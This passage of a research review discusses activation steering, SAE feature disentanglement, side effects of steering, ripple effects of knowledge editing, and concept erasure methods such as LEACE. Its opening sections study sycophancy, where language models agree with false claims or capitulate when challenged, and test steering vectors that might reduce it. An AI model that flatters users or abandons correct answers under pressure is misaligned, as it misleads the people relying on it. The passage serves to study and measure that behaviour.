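They then steered with each vector. The table shows the change in the target behaviour and the larger of the changes in the other two, in percentage points, averaged over layers. The last column is the share of layers where the target moved by at least 3 points and at least three times as far as either of the others.

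| Model | Vector | Target | Largest side effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
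| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

The evidence that praise can be edited separately from agreement is good. Before steering, the model almost never agreed with a false claim, so the rate of agreement could have risen a lot if the praise vector also encouraged it.

The evidence for separate editing is much weaker for sycophantic agreement (with false claims) and genuine agreement (with true ones). Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer, so the unsteered model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. They then steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. But a single vector that makes the model agree more with everything would also have looked selective in both tests. Adding it would raise agreement with false claims, but agreement with true claims was already at its maximum.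 Subtracting it would lower agreement with true claims and barely change agreement with false ones, which had almost no room to fall.

The fall in the cosine doesn't require a special feature for sycophancy either. Suppose the activation is the sum of a vector ±u for whether the response agrees and a vector ±v for whether the claim is true, with u and v at right angles. If the four combinations are equally common, the difference of means is proportional to u − v for sycophantic agreement and to u + v for genuine agreement. The cosine between them is

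(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²) / (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)

This value is 0.99 when v is 7% as long as u, and 0.07 when v is 93% as long. A model would produce the observed pattern if it represented agreement from the start and represented the truth of the claim more strongly in later layers.

A harder test on TruthfulQA questions is less affected by these limits. Without steering, 49.8% of outputs agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with a true claim. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered agreement with misinformation by 4.5 points and agreement with true claims by 0.2. These are relative falls of 9% and 3%, so the edit was selective, but less so than the raw points suggest. Adding the genuine-agreement vector raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and agreement with misinformation by 0.9. These results support some separation between sycophancy and genuine agreement, though the effects are small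 and come from one layer of one model.

### A vector that also reduces agreement with the truth

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B both sides of 25 topics, such as "cats are better pets than dogs" and its reverse, or "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", and asked it to respond as a friend and say whether it agreed. Buchan classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. With only one side tested, a preference could look like sycophancy. For example, the model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually rejected the reverse, so it seems to have had a stable preference.

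The steering vector was the average layer 8 activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement. Adding it reduced agreement on sycophantic topics by 88.9%, from a baseline of 93%. It also reduced agreement with well-known facts, such as that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real, by 14.3%, from a baseline of 96%.

A contrast between agreement and disagreement was bound to cause some spillover, but that doesn't explain why the vector affected opinions so much more than facts. Buchan looked for the reason in the activations and found that the two kinds of agreement occupied distinct subspaces. Their similarity was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. But the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both subspaces. Buchan concludes that the model's activations contain a distinction that steering with this kind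 of vector can't exploit.

The subspaces may be distinct only because the two groups of statements differ in subject. The sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste, such as tea and coffee, while the factual ones were matters of science and history. The comparison with random splits doesn't control for this. Each statement always appeared in the same prompt, and Buchan recorded the activation before the answer began, so repeated trials of one statement should have almost identical activations. The 54 factual activations come from only six statements, so a random split puts trials of the same statement in both groups, which makes the groups look alike. Splitting the opinion topics into two groups by subject would be a fairer comparison.

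### Why the two studies disagree

| | Vennemeyer and colleagues | Buchan |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Each behaviour against all other responses | Disagreement against agreement |
| Claims | True and false claims about the same subjects | Opinions, misconceptions and facts |
| Activation read | At the end of the response | Just before the answer |
| Layer | Effects appear from about layer 20 | Layer 8 |
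| Model | Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-8B |

Any of these differences could explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Buchan's contrast contains general agreement by construction. Layer 8 may also come before the two kinds of agreement separate, although Buchan found the same lack of selectivity at layer 16 and almost no effect at layer 24. Or the results may not conflict, since a general agreement vector could have passed the other study's main tests.

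Buchan offers two further explanations. The distinction might exist in a few attention heads and become diluted in the residual stream. If so, steering those heads should be selective. Alternatively, the same disturbance might grow differently when the model generates an opinion than when it generates a fact. In that case, steering heads at one layer should fail too.

A simpler possibility is that the model was more certain about the facts. Suppose the vector lowers the log odds of "yes" by 5 for every statement. If a statement about cats starts at log odds of 3, agreement falls from 95% to 12%. If a statement about the Earth starts at 8, agreement falls from 99.97% to 95%. With 20 trials per statement, the two starting rates would be hard to tell apart. Buchan argues that the similar baselines rule out differences in how far agreement could fall as an explanation, but similar rates near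 100% can correspond to very different log odds. Buchan acknowledges that agreeing with both sides may be a sign of shallow agreement.

The effect of the prompt fits this account. Without the instruction to act as a friend, agreement on three sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%, so the instruction pushed the model strongly towards "yes". If it also raised the log odds of agreeing with facts, steering would have reduced that agreement less. Consistent with this, weaker steering with the vector reduced agreement with three facts by 30 percentage points under the neutral prompt and by only 3 under the friendly one, though each figure comes from about 30 trials.

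One experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would use one model and a set of claims that cross truth with agreement on the same subjects. The questions would be hard enough that the unsteered model accepts both true and false claims about half the time. Researchers would build both kinds of vector from these data at several layers, steer in both directions, and record the change in log odds. If only the vector from crossed data were selective at layer 8, the contrast data would explain the disagreement. If that vector became selective only at later layers, the layer would matter as well. If both vectors shifted true and false claims equally at every layer, the earlier selectivity probably came from the starting points.

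Such an experiment would also have to rule out a change in how likely the model is to produce particular words. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) controls for this by repeating a multiple-choice test with the options in reverse order, and with the vector applied only to the prompt or only to the answer.

### A direction that cross-validation removed

Vennemeyer and colleagues read activations after the response, when the text already shows whether the model agreed. Predicting agreement beforehand is harder. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged their answers with one of four fixed messages, such as "Are you sure?" or an appeal to expertise. When the first answer was right, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%. The researchers looked for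 a direction that would predict these switches from the activation just before the second answer.

A model switches more easily on some questions than on others, so to remove this confound, Aamir and Bin Adil compared switching with holding firm on the same question and averaged the differences. In a pilot with 52 conversations, the resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.53 when they tested it on questions they had left out. AUROC is the chance that the direction ranks a random switch above a random non-switch, so guessing gives 0.5. The first score could be high because the activations had 1,536 entries, enough to separate almost any 52 examples however they were labelled.

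With the full data, the best scores on held-out questions were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama, well short of the 0.70 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. The same procedure scored a perfect 1.000 at detecting whether a challenge was present. That control was easy because a challenge makes the prompt longer, so it doesn't show that the procedure would find a subtle direction. The researchers had planned to intervene on the direction only if it reached the minimum, so they ran no steering experiment. Their result doesn't cover larger models, attention heads or nonlinear representations.

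Matching by question also left little to compare. The models always chose their most likely answer, so the first answer to a given question was the same every time, and only the wording of the challenge differed. There were only four fixed challenge sentences, so within each question, the effect of switching could not be separated from the effect of the wording. Paraphrasing each challenge in many ways would let the model's response vary without being tied to a particular sentence.

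## Does editing one disentangled feature leave the other concepts alone?

A feature that responds only to the past tense may still change a text's sentiment when someone increases its activation. The encoder determines what activates a feature, while the feature's effect on the output depends on its decoder direction and on the rest of the network. Mueller and colleagues measured both, using sentences whose concepts they controlled.

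Their grammar generates sentences and labels each with four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). A negative fantasy sentence in the past tense might describe a malevolent dragon damaging a corrupted land. The training set contained 382,459 sentences. To confound two concepts, the researchers repeated sentences with a particular combination, such as positive sentiment and science, until the two reached a chosen correlation. The concepts were uncorrelated in the test sentences.

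They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, along with sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between sentences. For comparison, they also trained linear probes on the labels. They used five scores to measure how well the features match the concepts.

| Score | What a high value means |
|---|---|
| Mean correlation coefficient (MCC) | Each concept has one feature that tracks it closely |
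| Disentanglement | Each feature helps predict only one concept |
| Completeness | Each concept depends on only one feature |
| Informativeness | A classifier can predict the concepts from the features |
| Explicitness | A simple classifier is enough |

A feature's disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of its importance across the concepts. With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, a feature scores 1 if it helps predict only tense, 0.5 if its importance is split evenly between tense and sentiment, and 0 if it is equally useful for predicting all four concepts.

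All the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. In other words, most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. For most of the SAEs, giving a probe more than about ten features helped little.

Probes had the highest MCC until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. The sparse shift autoencoders' MCC stayed level even at a correlation of 1, but this doesn't show that they separated the two concepts, because a feature that blends both equally would still have a correlation of 0.71 with each in the test sentences.

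### Steering one feature at a time

Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a feature might not change its own concept but would rarely affect the others. For each concept value, such as "past tense", they took the feature most correlated with it and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They also added back the part of the activation that the autoencoder did not reconstruct, so that only the edit could change the result. They then used probes on the final layer to estimate how much the log odds of every concept value changed.

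Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in value j when they steer the feature for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of feature i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of value i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

where both sums leave out all values of the concept to which i belongs. Selectivity is low if the feature for past tense also moves sentiment, and independence is low if the features for other concepts also move past tense. A score of 1 means that the unwanted effects add up to as much as the intended one, and there is no upper limit. The table gives the mean for each autoencoder, with the highest score in brackets, when the training correlation was 0.1.

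| Model | Autoencoder | Selectivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.32 (0.53) |
| | TopK | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.60 (0.86) |
| | Sparse shift | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.65) |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| | TopK | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| | Sparse shift | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.50 (1.67) |

Every mean selectivity is below 1, so the unwanted effects typically added up to more than the intended one. Confounding in the autoencoders' training data was probably not the main cause, because when the correlation rose to 0.9, the mean selectivity of TopK features fell to 0.53 on Pythia but rose to 0.67 on Gemma.

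The scores make the spillover look larger than it is for any one concept. If the sums include every value of the other three concepts, they have seven to nine terms, and a feature that moved every value equally would score only 0.11 to 0.14. A selectivity of 0.45 would then mean that the other values moved, on average, a little over a quarter as much as the target. A shift in tense also counts twice, once for past and once for present. So the features mostly matched their labels, but a developer who needed tense to stay fixed could not have relied on them.

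### Effects that add up can still spill over

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once to test whether the features were disjoint, meaning that their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. Here is an invented example with a sentiment feature and a tense feature, with effects in log odds.

| Edit | Positive sentiment | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment feature alone | +2.0 | +0.8 |
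| Tense feature alone | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Both together | +1.5 | +2.3 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the first two, so the features are disjoint, but each changes both concepts. Counting only these two values, the sentiment feature has a selectivity of 2.0/0.8 = 2.5. Positive sentiment has an independence of 2.0/0.5 = 4.

The real features behaved much like this. Across strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation, the sums of the features' separate effects predicted their joint effects with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Even an R² of 0.995 allows typical errors of about 7% of the spread in the measured effects, so small interactions could remain. But interactions can't explain most of the spillover, because it also appeared when the researchers steered one feature at a time.

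If effects are also proportional to strength, a developer can use additivity to cancel the spillover. In the example, steering the sentiment feature at 0.88 times its original strength and the tense feature at −0.47 times its original strength raises sentiment by 2.0 and leaves tense unchanged. This requires measuring every protected concept first. It also assumes that negative steering works like positive steering in reverse, which the additivity test did not cover.

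*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) also found that steering separate components does not always produce separate effects. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The researchers steered nine concepts by promoting the experts associated with each. Two concepts responded strongly and specifically, but steering the concepts that responded more weakly also raised the probability of words for other concepts. The overlap between two concepts' paths through the experts did not predict this leakage.

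### Detecting a concept and producing it

One possible explanation is that Mueller and colleagues steered the wrong features. They chose features that detect a concept in the input, but other features may control whether it appears in the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score the two roles separately. They project a feature's decoder direction onto the vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it most promotes. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top-activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt and measure how much the highest-ranked token on the list gains in rank and probability.

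In Gemma-2, features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. One layer 8 feature detected the word "primary" with an input score of 0.82. Steering with it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated the word "school". Steering with a layer 22 feature that had an output score of 0.81 produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

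Removing features with low output scores improved steering on AxBench. For Gemma-2-9B, the steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over AxBench's original SAE results of 0.191 and 0.140, but part of that gain must come from other differences in setup, since even their unfiltered features scored higher than the original results. These scores don't measure whether unrelated concepts changed.

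Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with features chosen by influence. They multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of the final probe's score with respect to that activation, and steered the feature with the highest average. The effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly, so choosing the wrong kind of feature doesn't fully explain the spillover. But the new method chose features for their effect on the target, and a search that also penalised effects on other concepts might have found more selective ones.

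The components that most affect a model's output can also carry unwanted information. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models examples of relations such as antonyms, in open-ended and multiple-choice formats. They ranked attention heads by their effect on the answer and, separately, by how consistently the heads represented the relation across formats. In each model, the two top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads.

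Opiełka and colleagues then built a steering vector from each group of heads. The antonym vector from the influential heads raised the probability of "sweet" after "salty" by 56 percentage points when they extracted it from open-ended English examples. When they extracted it from multiple-choice examples, it instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The vector from the more consistent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points with the open-ended examples and by 35 with the multiple-choice ones. It generally had a weaker effect when the examples and the prompt had the same format, but it carried over less of the examples' format.

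### Changes after the edit

Mueller and colleagues placed their ordinary SAEs halfway through each model, so the later layers could also have mixed the concepts before the probes measured them. Later layers can also undo an edit. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found that adding a probe's weights at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B had little effect because later layers corrected for it. Adding the weights across seven layers worked, as did adding a difference of means at one layer.

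However, this can't explain the spillover from the sparse shift autoencoders. Mueller and colleagues trained these on the final layer, the same layer the probes use. If nothing such as normalisation comes between them, an edit adds a multiple of the concept's fixed decoder direction v to the activation, and the score of a probe with weights w changes by that multiple of w·v. Any spillover then comes from the overlap between v and another concept's probe. The strength of the edit multiplies every effect equally, so it cancels out of the selectivity score. The effects of two edits must also add up, so we learn little about the model from the near-perfect R² for these autoencoders.

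The more likely cause is that the autoencoders learned directions that still blend the concepts. The theorem behind them requires changes that vary continuously in size, but each concept in the grammar has only a few values.

### Straight lines through curved representations

An edit can also push the activation into a region that the model never reaches on ordinary text. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied this using the circle of weekdays. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one day to another, either in a straight line or along the curve.

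If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, almost equally far from every day. In the experiment, moving along the curve shifted the model's answer through the intermediate days in order. Moving along a straight line made probability jump between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any single day. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs on the straight path were on average 2.8 times as far from the model's natural outputs as those on the curve, by the researchers' measure.

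Wurgaft and colleagues also achieved some separate control over two properties. They used prompts to teach the model a five-by-five grid of arbitrary words and fitted a curved surface to its activations. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the horizontal position in the grid with little effect on the vertical position, and moving along the other changed the vertical position with little effect on the horizontal.

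The fitted curve passes through the average activation for every answer, so it was bound to stay close to normal activations. Fitting it requires labelled examples of each answer. Voice and tense have only two values each, so there are no intermediate values for a curve to follow. But Mueller and colleagues set features to five times their highest recorded value, which probably pushed the activations well outside their normal range and may have contributed to the spillover from the mid-network SAEs.

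### Predicting which concepts will move

Some spillover depends on how the concepts are related in meaning. Bigelow and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate them for six emotions after each sentence. Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The researchers used the unsteered ratings to build a map of the emotions, and found that steering towards one emotion generally raised the ratings for nearby emotions more than those for distant ones. The correlation between closeness on the map and the effect of steering was 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres.

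These correlations may include each concept paired with itself. That would inflate them, because a concept is closest to itself and steering it usually affects it most. Six genres make 36 ordered pairs if each genre is also paired with itself and 30 if not, and the p-value for genres, 0.01, is about what 36 pairs would give.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found a less orderly pattern among 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered, whereas similarity doesn't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant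 effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

Estimating how a vector changes through later layers, then applying a probe for the other behaviour, gave better forecasts of side effects. In 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged, this method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease, using only data from the unsteered model.

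The geometry of a model's activations can also help predict whether steering will work. Braun studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Neither measure shows whether other concepts will stay fixed.

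In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that SAE features with many close neighbours generally needed less steering strength to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength reached −0.55 in one setting but was weaker in most others. They suggest that steering a feature also pushes its neighbours, because their directions overlap. The features that are easiest to steer might therefore also cause the most spillover, but they did not measure side effects.

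### How far the result generalises

The experiment by Mueller and colleagues covers four concepts, two small models and simple generated sentences. This narrow setting gave them exact labels, but it can't show how often spillover occurs in ordinary use. Generating sentences from a grammar that varies the concepts separately may not make selective editing easier, because the models learned from natural text. Scientific writing in that text may favour the passive voice, so a change in voice after steering towards science could reflect an association the model had learned.

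The fixed strength is a more serious objection for the SAEs in the middle layers. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts in three models and found that the range of useful strengths varied substantially between concepts, prompts and methods, so five times the maximum was probably too strong for some features. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that side effects also tend to grow with the effect on the target, so a high setting may exaggerate them. A fairer comparison would adjust each feature's strength until every target moved by the same amount.

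Ong and colleagues avoided several of these problems by keeping each vector within the range where the text remained coherent and having a separate language model score the text. Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs still showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. But many of the behaviours, such as thoroughness and depth of explanation, overlap in meaning, and a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation. The vectors were also differences of means, so the results don't show how features that pass tests of disentanglement would behave in larger models.

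Probes add further uncertainty. Mueller and colleagues trained the final probes on ordinary activations, so the probes may be inaccurate when steering produces very different ones. Reading the generated text instead would not have helped much with Pythia-70M, which repeated itself on one prompt even without steering. Gemma wrote coherent text. When the researchers steered it towards science after "Once upon a time," it wrote about a girl born with a heart defect. The story had moved closer to science, but its subject had also become sadder.

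## Should editing one concept change the concepts linked to it?

A story about a girl with a heart defect would normally be sad, so the sadness in Gemma's story may not have been a mistake. One developer might want the mood to follow the subject, while another might want to add science and keep the story cheerful. A request to change one concept and leave everything else alone could mean either result.

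The difference is easier to see with three concepts in a collection of letters. A more formal audience (A) makes a letter more polite (P), and politeness makes it longer (L), because polite phrases take more words:

P = 0.8A + noise

L = 100 + 20P + noise

A and P each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and L counts words. The causal graph is A → P → L.

Suppose a developer wants to raise the politeness of a letter from p to p + 1. To let the length change in response, they would apply do(P = p + 1), which replaces the equation for politeness and keeps the one for length. To hold the length fixed, they would apply do(P = p + 1, L = l), where l is the current length. This replaces both equations.

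| | Audience | Politeness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects follow, do(P = p + 1) | 0 | +1 | +20 |
| Effects stay fixed, do(P = p + 1, L = l) | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Average difference between existing letters one unit apart in politeness | +0.8 | +1 | +20 |

If editing politeness should also change its effects, an extra 20 words are correct and an unchanged length is an error. If the effects should stay fixed, the extra words are spillover. The audience shouldn't change in either case, because politeness doesn't cause it. The last row shows what a contrast between polite and impolite letters would pick up, including the audience, which is confounded with politeness.

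The right steering vector also depends on where in the network the developer adds it. If later layers compute the length from the politeness direction, adding that direction makes the letter longer, and keeping the length fixed takes a second edit. If the activation already stores the length separately, adding the politeness direction doesn't change it, so a developer who wants a longer letter too has to edit the length as well.

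### Changing a fact and what follows from it

The case for letting an edit change linked concepts is clearest in factual editing. If an editor changes Lionel Messi's team from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model should also change its answer about which league he plays in. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called such consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. The table shows its six tests for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

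| Test | What the question asks about | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas's sibling | Changes |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings | Changes |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Changes |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Changes |
| Preservation | Prince's existing sibling, Tyka Nelson | Stays |
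| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Stays |

Cohen and colleagues took 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects from the database Wikidata. They wrote rules by hand for 54 relations and used an average of 19 to 27 questions per edit. They tested three methods that change a model's weights, counting only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" worked better, scoring 29 points higher on LLaMA than the weight-editing method ROME. In at least 68% of the failures they examined, the model gave a new wrong answer or declined to answer instead of repeating the old answer.

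Under the benchmark, giving Prince a new sibling should not change his mother. This is questionable, because one of the benchmark's own rules gives siblings the same mother. If Nicholas had a different mother, the editor would have to change Nicholas's mother, change Prince's, or make them half-siblings, and the edit doesn't determine which.

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue that this problem is common. A model that learns Obama and Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. Which is right depends on what the model already believes, so two rational readers could draw different conclusions from the same fact. To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on sentences generated from known facts and compared it with an ideal Bayesian reasoner.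 After edits, the model's probabilities consistently differed from the reasoner's.

Learning that something is true also has different consequences from making it true. Someone who learns that a letter is one unit more polite than they thought should also expect its audience to be 0.8 units more formal. Correcting a mistaken fact in a model is like learning, so the last row of the letters table applies, and even a change in a cause of the edited concept can be correct. If the operator were steering the model's behaviour instead, the same change would be spillover.

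In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, a model from 2021. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but the edits also broke 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. These facts broke more often when their internal representations were close to that of the edited fact.

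Huang and colleagues' method first lists the related facts that should change and those that should stay, then plans the edit around both lists. On LLaMA 3 8B, it scored 72.1% on logical generalisation, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier method, and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 58.7%. When they removed the part that protects unchanged facts, relation specificity fell to 56.1% but logical generalisation only to 70.8%. Removing the part that coordinates the changes lowered logical generalisation to 61.2% and relation specificity to 68.3%. An editor can therefore control changes to some related facts partly separately from the protection of others, once someone has decided which facts belong on which list.

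These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023. Huang and colleagues included failed edits, and they applied 839 edits in sequence, so damage from earlier edits could build up.

### When one concept implies another

Some linked concepts have to change together. A polite letter can be short or long, but an edit that moves Tokyo to France must also change Tokyo's continent to be consistent. Park and colleagues' guarantee for writing vectors applies only to causally separable concepts, so it does not cover pairs like country and continent.

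Sakata, Ito and colleagues studied hierarchies of this kind in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026). They estimated a linear map from the activation of a child, such as Tokyo, to that of its parent, Japan, at a later layer, then inverted the map to get a direction for each parent. To move Paris from France to Germany, they subtracted the France direction and added the Germany direction at every layer. They counted the edit as successful if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

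The measure of side effects was how often a correct answer became wrong when the same edit was applied to a place in a third country. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B across places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

| Source of the directions | Success | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Child-to-parent map | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Linear classifier | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Average activation of each parent's children | 0.16 | 0.06 |

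The child-to-parent map succeeded much more often than the classifier, with only slightly more side effects. But its ratio of success to side effects, about 2.7, is the same as for simple averages, so its advantage over averages may come from a stronger edit rather than a more selective one.

These side effects concern unrelated inputs, so Sakata and colleagues tested linked concepts separately. They edited only a concept's direct parent, such as the country a city is in, and then asked the model about higher levels, such as the region and continent. If the edit moves Tokyo from Japan to China, the model should still place it in Eastern Asia and Asia. If the edit moves Tokyo to France, the model should place it in Western Europe and Europe.

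For places in Llama 3.1 8B, the region and continent stayed correct in 85% of the cases where only the country should have changed. The simple averages scored 87%, but they often failed to change anything, so preservation alone is weak evidence of a good edit. When all three levels should have changed, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. The continent changed more often than the country, which suggests that the step from Japan to France already includes a step from Asia to Europe, and that the model did not derive the continent from the new country. Sakata and colleagues do not claim that the change spread level by level.

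### Erasing a concept and what gives it away

A developer may want to remove a concept from a model's activations altogether, for example to stop the model from using a person's gender. Linked concepts then cause a different problem, because they can reveal the erased concept.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for removing a concept from activations so that no linear predictor can recover it. The formula makes the average activation the same for every value of the concept, which is equivalent to making every entry of the activation uncorrelated with the concept. For any convex measure of error, a linear predictor then does no better on average than it would if given only these averages. Since the averages are identical, it can't beat a constant guess. Of all the linear maps plus a constant shift that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared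 change to the activations.

The guarantee applies to the data used to fit the formula and does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose an activation is 0 for impolite texts and either −1 or 1, with equal probability, for polite ones. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but the square of the activation is 0 for every impolite text and 1 for every polite one. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could recover a concept in a similar way. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply LEACE at every layer in turn, though this does not extend the guarantee to nonlinear classifiers.

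LEACE also removes part of any concept correlated with the target. Suppose an activation has two entries, a letter's audience (A) and its politeness (P), with a correlation of 0.8. Erasing politeness with LEACE turns (A, P) into (A − 0.8P, 0). A linear reader could recover the audience exactly before the edit, but can explain only 36% of its variance afterwards. Setting only the second entry to zero would keep the audience intact, but a linear reader could then use the audience to explain 64% of the variance in politeness. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering designed to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE when the activation's entries have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. That result doesn't apply here because A and P are correlated.

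*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conflict is unavoidable. In its example, a hospital shares numerical summaries of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. In the paper's data, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The hospital could try to hide the tube from someone who sees only the summaries, or from someone who also knows the diagnosis.

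No edit can hide the tube from linear readers both overall and within each diagnosis group while still letting them detect the diagnosis. The overall covariance between the summaries and the tube is a weighted average of the covariances within the two groups, plus a term proportional to the difference between the groups' average summaries. If the overall covariance and both within-group covariances are zero, that term must be zero too. The two groups then have the same average summary, so a linear reader can't tell them apart.

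LEACE makes the total covariance zero. After He and colleagues applied it, an attack using the summaries predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone would have, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant, which removes only the covariances within each group, recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear readers had lost under LEACE. The experiments used image models, but the same algebra applies to a language model's activations.

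### Erasing a concept from nonlinear readers

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) try to block nonlinear readers as well. They assume that each activation is x = f(u, c), where c is the concept to erase, u is everything to keep, and different pairs (u, c) always give different activations. An autoencoder turns x into a code z and rebuilds x from z and c. Training penalises reconstruction error and statistical dependence between z and c. If both reach zero, no reader can learn anything about c from z, and z keeps as much information about x as any code independent of c can.

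The proof assumes that u and c are independent. If they are dependent, erasing c conflicts with keeping all of u. For example, if c is politeness and u includes the audience, anyone who could read the audience from z could use it to predict politeness.

An encoder could partly avoid the conflict by storing the audience's formality as a rank among the audiences of equally polite letters. As in Darmois's construction, this rank is independent of politeness, and the decoder can combine the two to recover the audience. But if a developer changes the politeness value given to the decoder, the audience changes too, for example from one typical of impolite letters to one typical of polite letters.

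Simai and colleagues tested how much dependence matters in a simulation where u consists of three normal variables and c has four classes. A number α sets how strongly c depends on the first variable. They knew f, so they could compare each converted activation with the correct one, f(u, c′), where c′ is the new class.

| α | Error after conversion | Error if left unchanged | Classified as the new class |
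|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 1.530 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.533 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.206 | 1.544 | 100% |

The error grew nearly twentyfold, but at α = 1 it was still only 13% of the error from making no edit. A classifier assigned every converted activation to the new class throughout, so testing only the target concept would not have revealed the growing error.

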